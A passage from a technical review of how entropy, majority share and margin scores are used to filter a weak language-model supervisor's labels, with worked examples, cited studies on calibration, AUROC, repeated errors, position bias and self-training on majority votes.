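| Answer shares | Majority share | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.50 |

An entropy cutoff of 1.0 would keep the question with an even split between two answers and discard the one where one answer has a share of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each. If the supervisor is calibrated, the majority answer to the discarded question is correct 60% of the time, while either answer to the kept question is correct at most 50% of the time. Using the margin instead avoids this mistake, but it ranks the table's last distribution higher than its first, even though the last one's majority answer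 is less likely to be correct.

With only two options, the choice of score doesn't affect the ranking. If the majority share is m, the margin is 2m − 1 and the entropy is h(1 − m). As m rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the entropy falls steadily from 0.69 to 0, so any cutoff on one score has an exact equivalent on the others. For example, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a majority share of 0.80 and a margin of 0.60.

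Entropy and majority share also differ little when each question has only five answers. From lowest entropy to highest, the possible splits have majority shares of 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so entropy ranks them in the same order and only breaks ties. The order first differs with six answers, where a 3 + 3 split has lower entropy than a 4 + 1 + 1 split (0.69 against 0.87) even though its majority share is smaller.

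Whether entropy breaks the ties correctly depends on the supervisor. Entropy ranks a 3 + 2 split above a 3 + 1 + 1 split, and the margin does the opposite. Suppose a supervisor gives the correct answer to every four-option question half the time and each wrong answer a sixth of the time. The majority answer is then correct in 79% of 3 + 1 + 1 splits but only 71% of 3 + 2 splits, where the minority answer is more likely to be correct, so the margin ranks the splits correctly. Now suppose a different supervisor rules out two wrong options on half of the questions and guesses between the other two, but guesses among all four options on the rest. Its 3 + 1 + 1 splits come only from the questions where it guesses among all four, so their majority answers are correct 25% of the time. For 3 + 2 splits the figure is 46%, so entropy ranks the splits correctly.

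*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the three scores as measures of confidence, using two chatbots and two sets of school mathematics problems. For GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K, the majority share had the lowest calibration error, at 0.081, compared with 0.170 for the margin and 0.291 for an entropy score. For Qwen-turbo the order was reversed, with errors of 0.154 for the majority share, 0.127 for the margin and 0.104 for the entropy score. These figures are weak evidence about filtering, because calibration error depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Qwen-turbo was overconfident, and the entropy score may have done well because it tends to be lower. When five answers split 4 to 1, the majority share is 0.8 and the paper's entropy score, 1 − H/ln K, is 0.28.

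## How label accuracy falls as entropy rises in experiments

The toy supervisors above either know an answer, hold a misconception or guess, so by design their low-entropy labels are more accurate on average. To test whether real models behave the same way, researchers have a supervisor label questions with known answers, then check the labels. They often show the result as a bin plot, which groups the questions by entropy and gives the share of correct labels in each group.

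### The first bin plots

In Guo and Yang's experiments, the weak supervisor, a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, labelled questions from four datasets, including 5,000 from HellaSwag and 6,955 from ETHICS. They grouped the labels into bins by entropy. On all four datasets, label accuracy fell from each bin to the next as entropy rose.

The supervisor's overall accuracy limits how good the low-entropy labels can be:

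| Dataset | Task | Supervisor's accuracy | Highest possible accuracy of the lowest-entropy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible ending of a passage from four | 80.1% | 100% |
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | 40.4% | 81% |
| ETHICS | Judge whether someone in a story acted acceptably | 79.0% | 100% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 5.8% | 12% |

The last column assumes that the supervisor does as well on the questions it labels as on the test questions. If it gets 5.8% of the GSM8K problems right, and all of those are in the lowest-entropy half, that half is still only 11.6% accurate. A GSM8K bin would have to contain less than 11.6% of the problems for most of its labels to be correct. The prompt probably contributes to the poor score, since it asks for the number before the explanation.

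On HellaSwag, by contrast, a filter that keeps only the lowest-entropy half of the labels discards mostly correct ones. Even if every label it kept were correct, 60% of those it discarded would be correct too.

When accuracy falls steadily from the lowest-entropy bin to the highest, the evidence is stronger if there are more bins. If entropy were unrelated to accuracy, accuracy would still fall from each bin to the next about one time in six with three bins of similar size, and about one time in 120 with five. Two-answer questions like those in ETHICS allow few entropy values, and therefore few bins, so the fall there is weaker evidence than the one on MMLU. All four datasets show the same pattern, which is more convincing than any single plot.

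### What a falling average leaves out

Accuracy can fall steeply from bin to bin while every bin still contains both correct and wrong labels. In this invented example, a supervisor answers each of 1,000 questions five times:

| Entropy (nats) | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy in this bin | Retained fraction with the cutoff here | Accuracy of all retained labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
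| 0 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 140 | 60 | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 0.67 to 0.95 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 90% | 77% |
| 1.05 or more | 30 | 70 | 30% | 100% | 72% |

Accuracy drops by 20 points from each entropy bin to the next. Keeping only the unanimous labels would raise accuracy from 72% to 90%, but it would leave 50 wrong labels in the set and remove more correct labels (270) than wrong ones (230).

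Small bins are also noisy. If a bin has n labels and a share p of them is correct, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true accuracy is usually within two standard errors of the measured one. That is about 3 points either way for the 500 unanimous labels and 9 points for the 100 in the last bin. With only 10 labels in the last bin, it would be 29 points, and an apparent rise or fall there could easily be chance. The noisy bins are usually the high-entropy ones for a good supervisor, which gives inconsistent answers to few questions, but they may be the low-entropy ones for a poor supervisor.

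The last two columns of the table show accuracy against the fraction of labels retained. This curve is more useful than the bin plot for choosing a cutoff, because a filter keeps every bin up to the cutoff. When all labels are retained, accuracy equals the supervisor's overall accuracy, and it should rise as the cutoff gets stricter. If the curve is flat, the score does not help identify which labels are correct.

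### Measured curves

Label accuracy need not rise evenly as entropy falls. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) found on two tasks that accuracy rose sharply only when they kept the 10% of solutions with the lowest entropy. A cutoff that kept half of the solutions would not have produced this rise.

In the first task, Qwen2.5-0.5B solved word problems from the Orca-Math dataset. In the second, Llama3-8B wrote short programs to answer questions about images from the GQA dataset, for example by locating and counting objects. For each task, the researchers took the same model that wrote the solutions and trained it as a verifier on 200 questions with known answers. The verifier read each solution and output "true" or "false", and the researchers computed entropy from its next-token probabilities, not from repeated answers. The results therefore support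 filtering by a trained verifier's uncertainty, but they are only indirect evidence for filtering by how much a supervisor's repeated answers disagree.

The evidence for the sharp rise also comes from few examples. The researchers measured it on validation sets of 500 and 891 questions, so the lowest-entropy tenth contained at most 50 solutions in one set and 89 in the other. If half of 50 solutions are correct, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

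When Kato and colleagues ranked solutions by the verifier's probability instead of its entropy, the accuracy curve was almost flat. They attribute this to poor calibration, but overconfidence alone would not change the order of the scores. If the verifier could output only "true" or "false", the two rankings would be identical, so the difference presumably comes from the probability it gave to other tokens, which the entropy calculation included.

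Image labels show a similar pattern, though it was measured with a single cutoff at each stage. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) filtered labels on photographs of clouds with a 0.95 confidence threshold, the same value as in *CoVar*'s example. The retained labels were 94.6% accurate when the model had trained on 1% of the true labels and 97.7% when it had trained on 40%. The rejected labels were much less accurate in both cases.

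High accuracy among retained labels may only mean that the supervisor was already accurate, so retained labels should be compared with rejected ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* filtered majority answers by entropy on four sets of mathematics problems. On MultiArith, all 90 answers passed the filter and were correct, so the filter removed nothing. On GSM8K, 81 of 90 questions passed and 91% of their answers were correct, but the model already scored 89% without the filter on a sample of 100 questions. The AQuA result looks better, with 34 of the 35 retained answers correct, against an unfiltered accuracy of 88% on 50 questions. But with so few answers, the true accuracy of the retained labels could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

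The same paper has a proof that entropy filtering raises expected accuracy. The proof assumes that accuracy never increases with entropy, which is the relation a bin plot tests.

### Measuring separation with AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well entropy separates correct labels from wrong ones across all cutoffs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means entropy does no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means it separates the labels perfectly.

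In the invented example, 720 correct and 280 wrong labels make 201,600 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. The correct label has the lower entropy in 155,800 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.77. The 79% that Farquhar and colleagues found for semantic entropy is also an AUROC, expressed as a percentage.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested agreement between sampled answers on 36 combinations of model and dataset, using nine reasoning models and 1,000 questions from each dataset. For each question, they took one answer, sampled 100 more, and scored the first by the share of the 100 that matched it. This score had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.655 for the probabilities of the response's tokens and 0.635 for the confidence the model stated when asked.

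This score is a share of answers, not an entropy, but the two usually rank labels similarly. In a related comparison, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* classified 300 solutions by whether the model's answers became steadily more concentrated over the steps of the solution, once using entropy and once using the majority share. The two classifications matched for 298 of them.

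The results of Zollo and colleagues vary by dataset. These are the averages for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters:

| Dataset | Type of question | Accuracy | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 91% | 0.795 |
| PolyMath | Mathematics in eight languages | 85% | 0.903 |
| SciQ | Science | 61% | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 49% | 0.894 |
| WebQ | General knowledge | 38% | 0.718 |

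AUROC measures how well agreement separates correct answers from wrong ones, not how many answers are correct. About half of the TriviaQA answers are wrong, but agreement separates them well from the correct ones, so a filter can find and remove many of the errors. On GSM8K, the separation is weaker and only 9% of the answers are wrong. WebQ is the hardest case, with many wrong answers and the poorest separation.

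The smallest of the five models, Qwen3-0.6B, was the least accurate, averaging 46%, but it had the highest AUROC, 0.852, which is encouraging for weak supervision.

Even with a good AUROC, most low-entropy labels can be wrong, because AUROC does not depend on the overall share of correct labels. Suppose the supervisor in the invented example were right on only 5.8% of questions, like Llama2-7B on GSM8K, but its correct and wrong labels were each distributed across the bins as before. The AUROC would still be 0.77, but only 18% of the unanimous labels would be correct.

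The AUROC of 0.836 also depends on 100 extra answers per question. Five answers would measure agreement less precisely and would probably be worse at separating correct labels from wrong ones. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that, for questions with two possible answers, more answers make the majority more stable, but only up to a point. If a model gives its preferred answer 70% of the time, the paper's formula puts the chance that the majority goes the other way at no more than 8% for 31 answers and 0.03% for 101. More answers do not correct an error that the model keeps repeating.

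A filter also needs entropy to differ from question to question. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of 83 competition problems 32 times. Its answers were nearly unanimous on some problems and very scattered on others, so in this case entropy varied more than enough for a filter to use.

### Entropy within a single response

The entropy of next-token probabilities, averaged over one response, also tends to be lower when the response is correct. In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer 500 competition mathematics questions 20 times each. The average token entropy was 0.177 for correct responses and 0.371 for incorrect ones. It distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.746 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.760). The AUROC was lower for the highest entropy at any one token (0.677) and for the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens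 (0.724).

The model gave both correct and incorrect responses to 463 of the questions, and on 88% of these the incorrect responses had the higher average entropy. The AUROC of 0.746 is a better guide to how a filter would perform, because a filter has to compare labels on different questions, and some questions produce higher entropy than others whether or not the answer is right. The 88% figure comes from an easier comparison, between averages over several responses to the same question.

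Ding and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many of the 20 responses were correct. Incorrect responses had the lowest entropy on questions the model rarely or never solved, so errors were hardest to detect where they were most common.

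## Where entropy misleads

Entropy measures how much a supervisor's answers vary, not whether they are correct. Uncertainty and error usually occur together, which is why label accuracy fell as entropy rose in the experiments above. But a supervisor can consistently give the same wrong answer, and the filter will keep that label. The filter also discards good labels when the supervisor gives varied answers that are all correct.

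### Repeated errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) divided a model's errors into repeated and inconsistent ones. They took the model's answer to each question at a temperature of zero and, whenever it was wrong, drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They counted the error as repeated if all 16 answers had the same meaning and as inconsistent otherwise.

They then measured how well semantic entropy separates correct answers from each kind of error. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for repeated ones. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones.

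The low AUROCs follow almost directly from the definition. If every repeated error has zero entropy, a correct answer can match that entropy but never go below it, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The two values slightly above 0.5 presumably come from differences in how the researchers sampled or scored the answers. More queries do not help because the same errors recur, just as they did for the toy supervisor with fixed misconceptions, which could not exceed 83.3%.

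Tan and colleagues compared five Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. An entropy filter therefore helps less as supervisors improve. Suppose a small model makes repeated errors on 10% of questions and inconsistent errors on 30%, while a larger one makes each kind on 10%. A filter that removed every inconsistent error and no correct label would raise label accuracy from 60% to 86% for the small model, but only from 80% to 89% for the larger one.

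Some questions provoke repeated errors more than others, such as the 817 in TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. Cho and colleagues tested four models on TruthfulQA, from the small GPT-2 to Qwen2-7B, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 (0.58 for Qwen2-7B). Classifiers that used the models' internal states reached 0.80 to 0.94, but they had the advantage of training on true labels and judging answers supplied with the dataset instead of the model's own. The result still suggests that a model's internal states can contain information about correctness that is missing from its answers. Later sections discuss scores based on internal states as a remedy.

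The models' outputs were much more informative on ordinary questions than on TruthfulQA. The researchers asked Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" as a score. On three other datasets, this score had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a score from internal states. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was only 0.48. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit misconceptions, so these results show how badly a score based on outputs can fail, but are weak evidence of how often it fails on a typical dataset.

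Chatbot training can make repeated answers more common. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a model that had been through such training. When answers were grouped by shared word pairs, all ten fell into one group on 40% of the questions. Grouping them by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, raised this to 79%. Questions with only one group all have an entropy of zero, so entropy cannot rank them. Even at a higher temperature of 1.5, grouping by word pairs still put all the answers in one group on 38% of the questions.

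Liu compared versions of the same model to look for the cause. The pretrained Qwen3-14B gave a single group of answers on 1% of questions, and the chat version on 28.5%. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, the figure was 0% after pretraining, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4% after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect varied widely, and a series trained with a different recipe ended at only 0.5%. These results are a second reason, besides calibration, to prefer a supervisor whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning.

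### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science class collected the answers, each asking a model every assigned question 50 times. Some of the questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options.

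Ding counted agreement as high when the majority share was at least 0.8. With four options, that means an entropy of at most 0.72, so the audit approximates a filter with a fairly loose cutoff. The following figures are for GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | Accuracy of all majority answers | Share of results with high agreement | Accuracy when agreement is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
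| gpt-4.1-mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| gpt-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

If the models were calibrated, at least 80% of the high-agreement answers would be correct, but only 52% of gpt-4.1's were. Keeping only its high-agreement answers would have raised label accuracy by four points, compared with 12 to 14 points for the mini model. For every model, only about 30% to 38% of the answers below the threshold were correct, so the filter would have discarded mostly wrong labels. It would have done little for gpt-4.1 because its repeated answers rarely differed.

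The students wrote their own prompts and did not record which model versions they used. To check the pattern, Ding ran known versions of gpt-4.1 and the mini model on 48 of the questions, with 20 answers each. Both were 48% accurate, but the average majority share was 0.89 for gpt-4.1 and 0.82 for the mini model. An exploratory test of three Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had high agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement answers.

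Some of these errors come from GPQA questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. But chance does not explain the errors, because on 28% of the questions gpt-4.1 gave every student who asked a wrong answer with high agreement.

Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence on this is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. In Ding's audit, gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as expected by chance. The results differ partly in what they measure, since Tan's figure counts only errors that the second model repeated in every sample, while Ding's covers only questions that both models got wrong, with just three wrong options to choose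 from. A developer who combines supervisors can expect some shared errors to remain, especially on multiple-choice questions.

### Agreement on a letter

Part of the agreement in the audit came from the order of the options. In a control experiment, Ding gave gpt-4.1 and the mini model 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders, and collected 50 answers for each order. The majority answer was the same option in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for the mini model and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models also chose the last position, D, only about 15% of the time, whichever option it held, compared with 25% for an even spread.

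Accuracy also fell when the options were shuffled, from 50% to 29% for the mini model and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. These drops are weaker evidence of position bias than the changes in the chosen option. The correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters before shuffling, so a fixed preference for some letters should reduce accuracy by about the same amount in any order. With only 48 questions, the confidence intervals also overlap.

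Fifty answers to one version of a multiple-choice question can be less informative to a filter than a few answers to several versions. If a model favors a position, reordering the options, as Guo and Yang did, makes its answers disagree, which the filter can detect. Keeping only questions with the same majority answer in all three orders would have left about 17 of the 48 for the mini model and 27 for gpt-4.1.

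Varying the prompt exposes only the errors that depend on the prompt. A supervisor that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will output Sydney wherever it appears in the list of answers, and probably however the question is worded.

### Errors with reasoning switched on

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering affects repeated errors. The study used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. This avoids comparing newer reasoning models with older models, which also differ in size and training data. The models answered 1,171 questions from five datasets eight times in each mode.

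The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives n wrong answers to a question, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

C = sum over a of nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, the score is 6/20, or 0.3, when three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two differ from them and from each other, and it is 1 when all five are identical. Althoubi averaged this score over all questions with at least two wrong answers.

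Reasoning raised the average in all ten combinations of model and dataset, typically by about 0.13. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on 500 mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. The results for single datasets are noisy, but a rise in all ten combinations would be unlikely by chance. The score also rose in all nine cases with enough data when the comparison used only questions on which both modes produced at least two errors, so the increase was not just due to reasoning leaving only the hardest questions wrong.

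Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. In most comparisons, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose by a much smaller factor. Reasoning therefore probably leaves fewer low-entropy wrong labels in total, although the wrong labels that remain are harder to filter out.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on. A score or cutoff chosen with reasoning off may therefore not work once reasoning is turned on.

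### Questions with several right answers

High entropy can also mislead, because a question may have more than one correct answer. Wang and colleagues, who compared confidence scores for Llama-3.1-70B, give two questions as an example. One asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of 20 answers are acetaminophen. The other asks for any over-the-counter drug that treats a headache, and 6 of 20 answers are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen. In both cases, 90% of the answers are correct. If the two wrong answers to each question are the same, the entropy is 0.33 for the first question and 0.90 for the second, so a cutoff of 0.5 would keep the first and discard the second.

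To measure the effect, the researchers built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. They wrote them from the same templates, such as "name one person who received this award between these years", and changed details like the range of years to vary the number of correct answers. These are their results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence from agreement | Confidence from semantic entropy |
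|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% | 49.7% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% | 45.2% |

The questions became easier as the number of correct answers grew, yet both scores fell. In a dataset that mixes the four types, a filter would tend to discard the type the supervisor answers most accurately. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, because acetaminophen and ibuprofen differ in meaning.

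This problem is worse in larger models. Confidence from agreement was 15 points lower on questions with six correct answers than on questions with one for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and 6 points lower for the 8-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more of the correct answers and alternates between them. Filtering by entropy may therefore discard fewer good labels from a small weak supervisor than from a large one.

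The simplest precaution is to word questions so that they have one correct answer, for example by asking who first received an award. This is not possible for many useful tasks, such as summarizing or writing code, which have many good responses. A supervisor that produces a different good response each time gets the highest possible entropy.

### Refusals and invented citations

If a supervisor answers a question with "I can't help with that" every time, its entropy on that question is zero, so an entropy filter keeps the refusal as a label and the student learns to refuse. Liu cites audits of commercial chatbots in which safety filters produced the same refusal every time. Those audits were not about weak labels, so it is still unknown how many refusals an entropy filter would let through.

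Refusals also distort the scores of questions that the supervisor only sometimes answers. If three of five responses are refusals and the other two give the same answer, the entropy is 0.67 when refusals count as an answer and zero when they do not. Neither value is very useful, because the first treats refusal as a competing answer and the second relies on only two answers. It is safer to detect refusals separately and compute entropy only for questions with a minimum number of real answers.

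Discarding every refusal would be a mistake in datasets where some questions have no answer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) tested four models on 100 factual questions and 100 unanswerable ones, such as questions about people who do not exist. The correct response to an unanswerable question was to decline. Next-token entropy separated good responses from bad ones fairly well overall, with an AUROC of 0.757.

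Invented citations, however, had lower entropy than real ones. Mason and Anand explain that a model can produce a made-up citation fluently because it only has to follow a familiar format, such as a common surname and a recent year, while a real one requires specific details to which the model may assign lower probability.

This reversal concerns token entropy within a single response. Repeated queries might still expose an invented answer, because a model that invents a different author each time has high entropy over its answers even though each one has low token entropy. If the model invents the same author every time, only a check against a library catalogue or a similar source will reveal the error.

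### Repeated training on majority answers

In some forms of self-training, unlike the cases so far, the supervisor changes during training. The model answers each question several times, training rewards the answers that match the majority, and the updated model supplies the next round of answers. Each round lowers the entropy, even when the majority is wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the effect of one round. Let p be the majority share and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If a round of training ran until it reached the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty, the new majority share would be

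p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a majority share of 0.40 would grow to 0.64 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.93 after three, whether or not the answer is correct. Real training moves the share only part of the way in each step, but the researchers prove that it still approaches 1 if the same answer remains the majority answer and each step raises its share.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy in place of the majority vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. It changed a wrong answer to a correct one on two problems and did the reverse on one.

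On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding majority answers at first worked as well as rewarding correct ones. Later, agreement kept rising, but accuracy fell both among the majority answers and on separate test problems. He et al. tried five rewards based on the model's own agreement or confidence and tuned the training settings for each. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

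In an extreme case from their study of majority-vote labels, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on its own majority answers to 30 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The model started with an accuracy of 0.8%, so almost all the majority answers were wrong. During training, accuracy fell to zero while the average majority share approached 1, so a developer who looked only at entropy would have thought the model was steadily improving.

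These methods do improve accuracy on problems where the model starts out with better answers. In the same study, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 74.0% to 79.5% on 500 mathematics problems and from 43.1% to 52.7% on a smaller set of competition problems. These figures are averages over single answers, and much of the gain probably comes from making single answers as good as the original majority vote. Two models that the researchers followed closely went on to solve about 90% or more of the problems that their majority vote had solved at the start, as well as some that it had not.

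Initial average accuracy is an imperfect guide to whether training will help. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 22.0% to 33.6% on the competition problems but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on a set of ten-option mathematics questions. The share of problems on which the most common answer is correct would be a better guide, because that answer can be right even when most answers are wrong, if the errors are scattered. However, measuring this share requires some true labels.

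He et al. also found that small training sets were safer. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems did not cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. Even when they chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong, the model's scores on other problems improved. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the model only locally, so errors on them do not spread. This supports brief training on a small set of questions, but a developer who needs thousands of weak labels cannot rely on this effect.

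When a model trains repeatedly on its own majority answers, it becomes more consistent, and more questions fall below a fixed entropy cutoff. Eventually nearly all of them pass, including those with wrong majority answers. Computing the entropies once, before this training begins, avoids the drift but does not catch errors that the model already repeated at the start.

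## Cutoffs set without any true labels

Without true labels, a developer cannot measure label accuracy at different cutoffs and has to choose one from the entropies alone. A percentile rule fixes the amount of data, for example by keeping the half of the questions with the lowest entropy. An absolute rule fixes how closely the answers must agree, so the amount of data depends on how many questions meet that standard.

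### Keeping a fixed share of the questions

Guo and Yang empirically chose the 50th percentile of all the entropies in the dataset as their cutoff, and they keep every question at or below it. This makes the size of the training set predictable. If there are 1,000 questions with five versions each, 500 questions should remain, or 2,500 training examples. But the percentile doesn't depend on the supervisor's accuracy. They used the same one on HellaSwag, where the supervisor was right 80% of the time, and on GSM8K, where it was right 6% of the time. Weak-supervision benchmarks have led to a different default, 60%, which doesn't depend on the supervisor's accuracy either.

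Guo and Yang describe their rule as keeping half of the data, but ties can make it keep more. With five answers per question, entropy can take only seven values. If all five answers agree on 60% of the questions, the 50th percentile of entropy is zero and the rule keeps all 60%. Lowering the cutoff to the 40th or the 10th percentile changes nothing, and keeping only questions strictly below the cutoff would leave none. Ties above zero can also make the rule keep more than half. If 40% of the questions are unanimous and another 25% split 4 + 1, the 50th percentile is 0.50 and the rule keeps 65%. Yes/no questions have the most ties, because their entropy can take only three values.

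Drawing at random from the tied questions would bring the retained fraction back to exactly half, but on average it would not make the labels more accurate. Querying the supervisor more times per question can break some of the ties, but it takes more compute, and errors the supervisor repeats every time still have zero entropy, as do the answers it knows. The other option is to rank the tied questions by a second score, such as the average token entropy of the responses. That score has to separate correct from wrong labels among unanimous questions, which is harder than separating them across the whole dataset.

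### Requiring a fixed level of agreement

An absolute rule can guarantee that more than half of the supervisor's answers to each retained question match. The majority share is at least e^(−H), so any entropy below ln 2, or 0.69, is enough. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* gives the condition for normalised entropy, H divided by ln N, where N is the number of answers. If the cutoff is δ, the majority share is at least N^(−δ), which exceeds one half when

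δ < ln 2 / ln N

As a fraction of the maximum possible entropy, the limit is 0.63 for three answers, 0.43 for five and 0.30 for ten. Some questions with a clear majority still exceed it. For example, a 3 + 1 + 1 split has an entropy of 0.95, well above the unnormalized limit of 0.69.

The same normalised cutoff allows different levels of disagreement at different sample sizes. With five answers per question, a cutoff of 0.3 accepts only questions with unanimous answers, because a 4 + 1 split scores 0.31. With ten answers, the same cutoff accepts a 6 + 4 split, which scores 0.29. With three answers, any cutoff below 0.58 accepts only unanimous answers. Developers should list the splits a cutoff accepts before using it.

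Requiring all of a model's answers to a problem to match is a stricter standard when there are more answers. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a small model answered 18,000 difficult mathematics problems. Its answers all matched on 17% of the problems when it gave two answers per problem, 10% when it gave three and 7% when it gave four.

An absolute entropy cutoff does not fix how much data is kept. The cutoff in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* kept between 78% and 100% of the questions, depending on the dataset. It kept 90% of the questions from both GSM8K and SVAMP, another set of word problems, but 96% of the retained SVAMP labels were correct, five points more than for GSM8K. With 81 retained labels in each set, that difference could be due to chance.

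Researchers have used fixed entropy cutoffs in image classification and related tasks, computing the entropy from a network's predicted probabilities. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Label Correction via Entropy Thresholding*, set the cutoff at the average entropy of a partly trained network's predictions. They replaced a noisy label with the network's prediction if the prediction's entropy was below the cutoff, and otherwise kept the label. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *FisherMatch*, used a fixed cutoff to filter predictions of an object's orientation. Orientation isn't divided into classes, so they couldn't filter by the probability of the most likely class.

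Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification with Multi-View Voting and Entropy Ranking*, first kept the aerial images on which two networks agreed. They then recovered some of the others with an entropy cutoff, typically 1.5 for a dataset with 19 classes. The same cutoff would remove nothing from a set of four-option questions, whose entropy cannot exceed 1.39 nats. They chose the cutoff by grid search, which means trying many values and comparing the results, and this normally requires true labels.

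### A minimum share and a minimum lead

*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own majority answers. In its method, the majority answer becomes a training target only if its share is at least 0.375 and its lead over the next most common answer is more than 0.125. With 64 answers, this means at least 24 matching answers and a lead of at least nine.

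This rule and an entropy cutoff can give opposite results. Suppose 24 of the 64 answers match and the other 40 are all different. The most common answer is far ahead of every other, so the question passes, even though the entropy is 2.97. If the answers instead split 35 to 29, the lead is too small and the question fails, even though its entropy of just under 0.69 would pass the strict-majority test. The two-part rule suits open-ended problems on which wrong answers rarely agree. *CoVar* applies a similar idea to images. It accepts a label when the top class has a high probability and the remainder is spread evenly over the other classes.

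Yan and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with plain majority voting and leaving the rest of their method unchanged. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition problems fell from 8.4% to 3.9%, while accuracy on the easier AMC problems rose slightly, from 41.5% to 41.8%. They also varied the numbers, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

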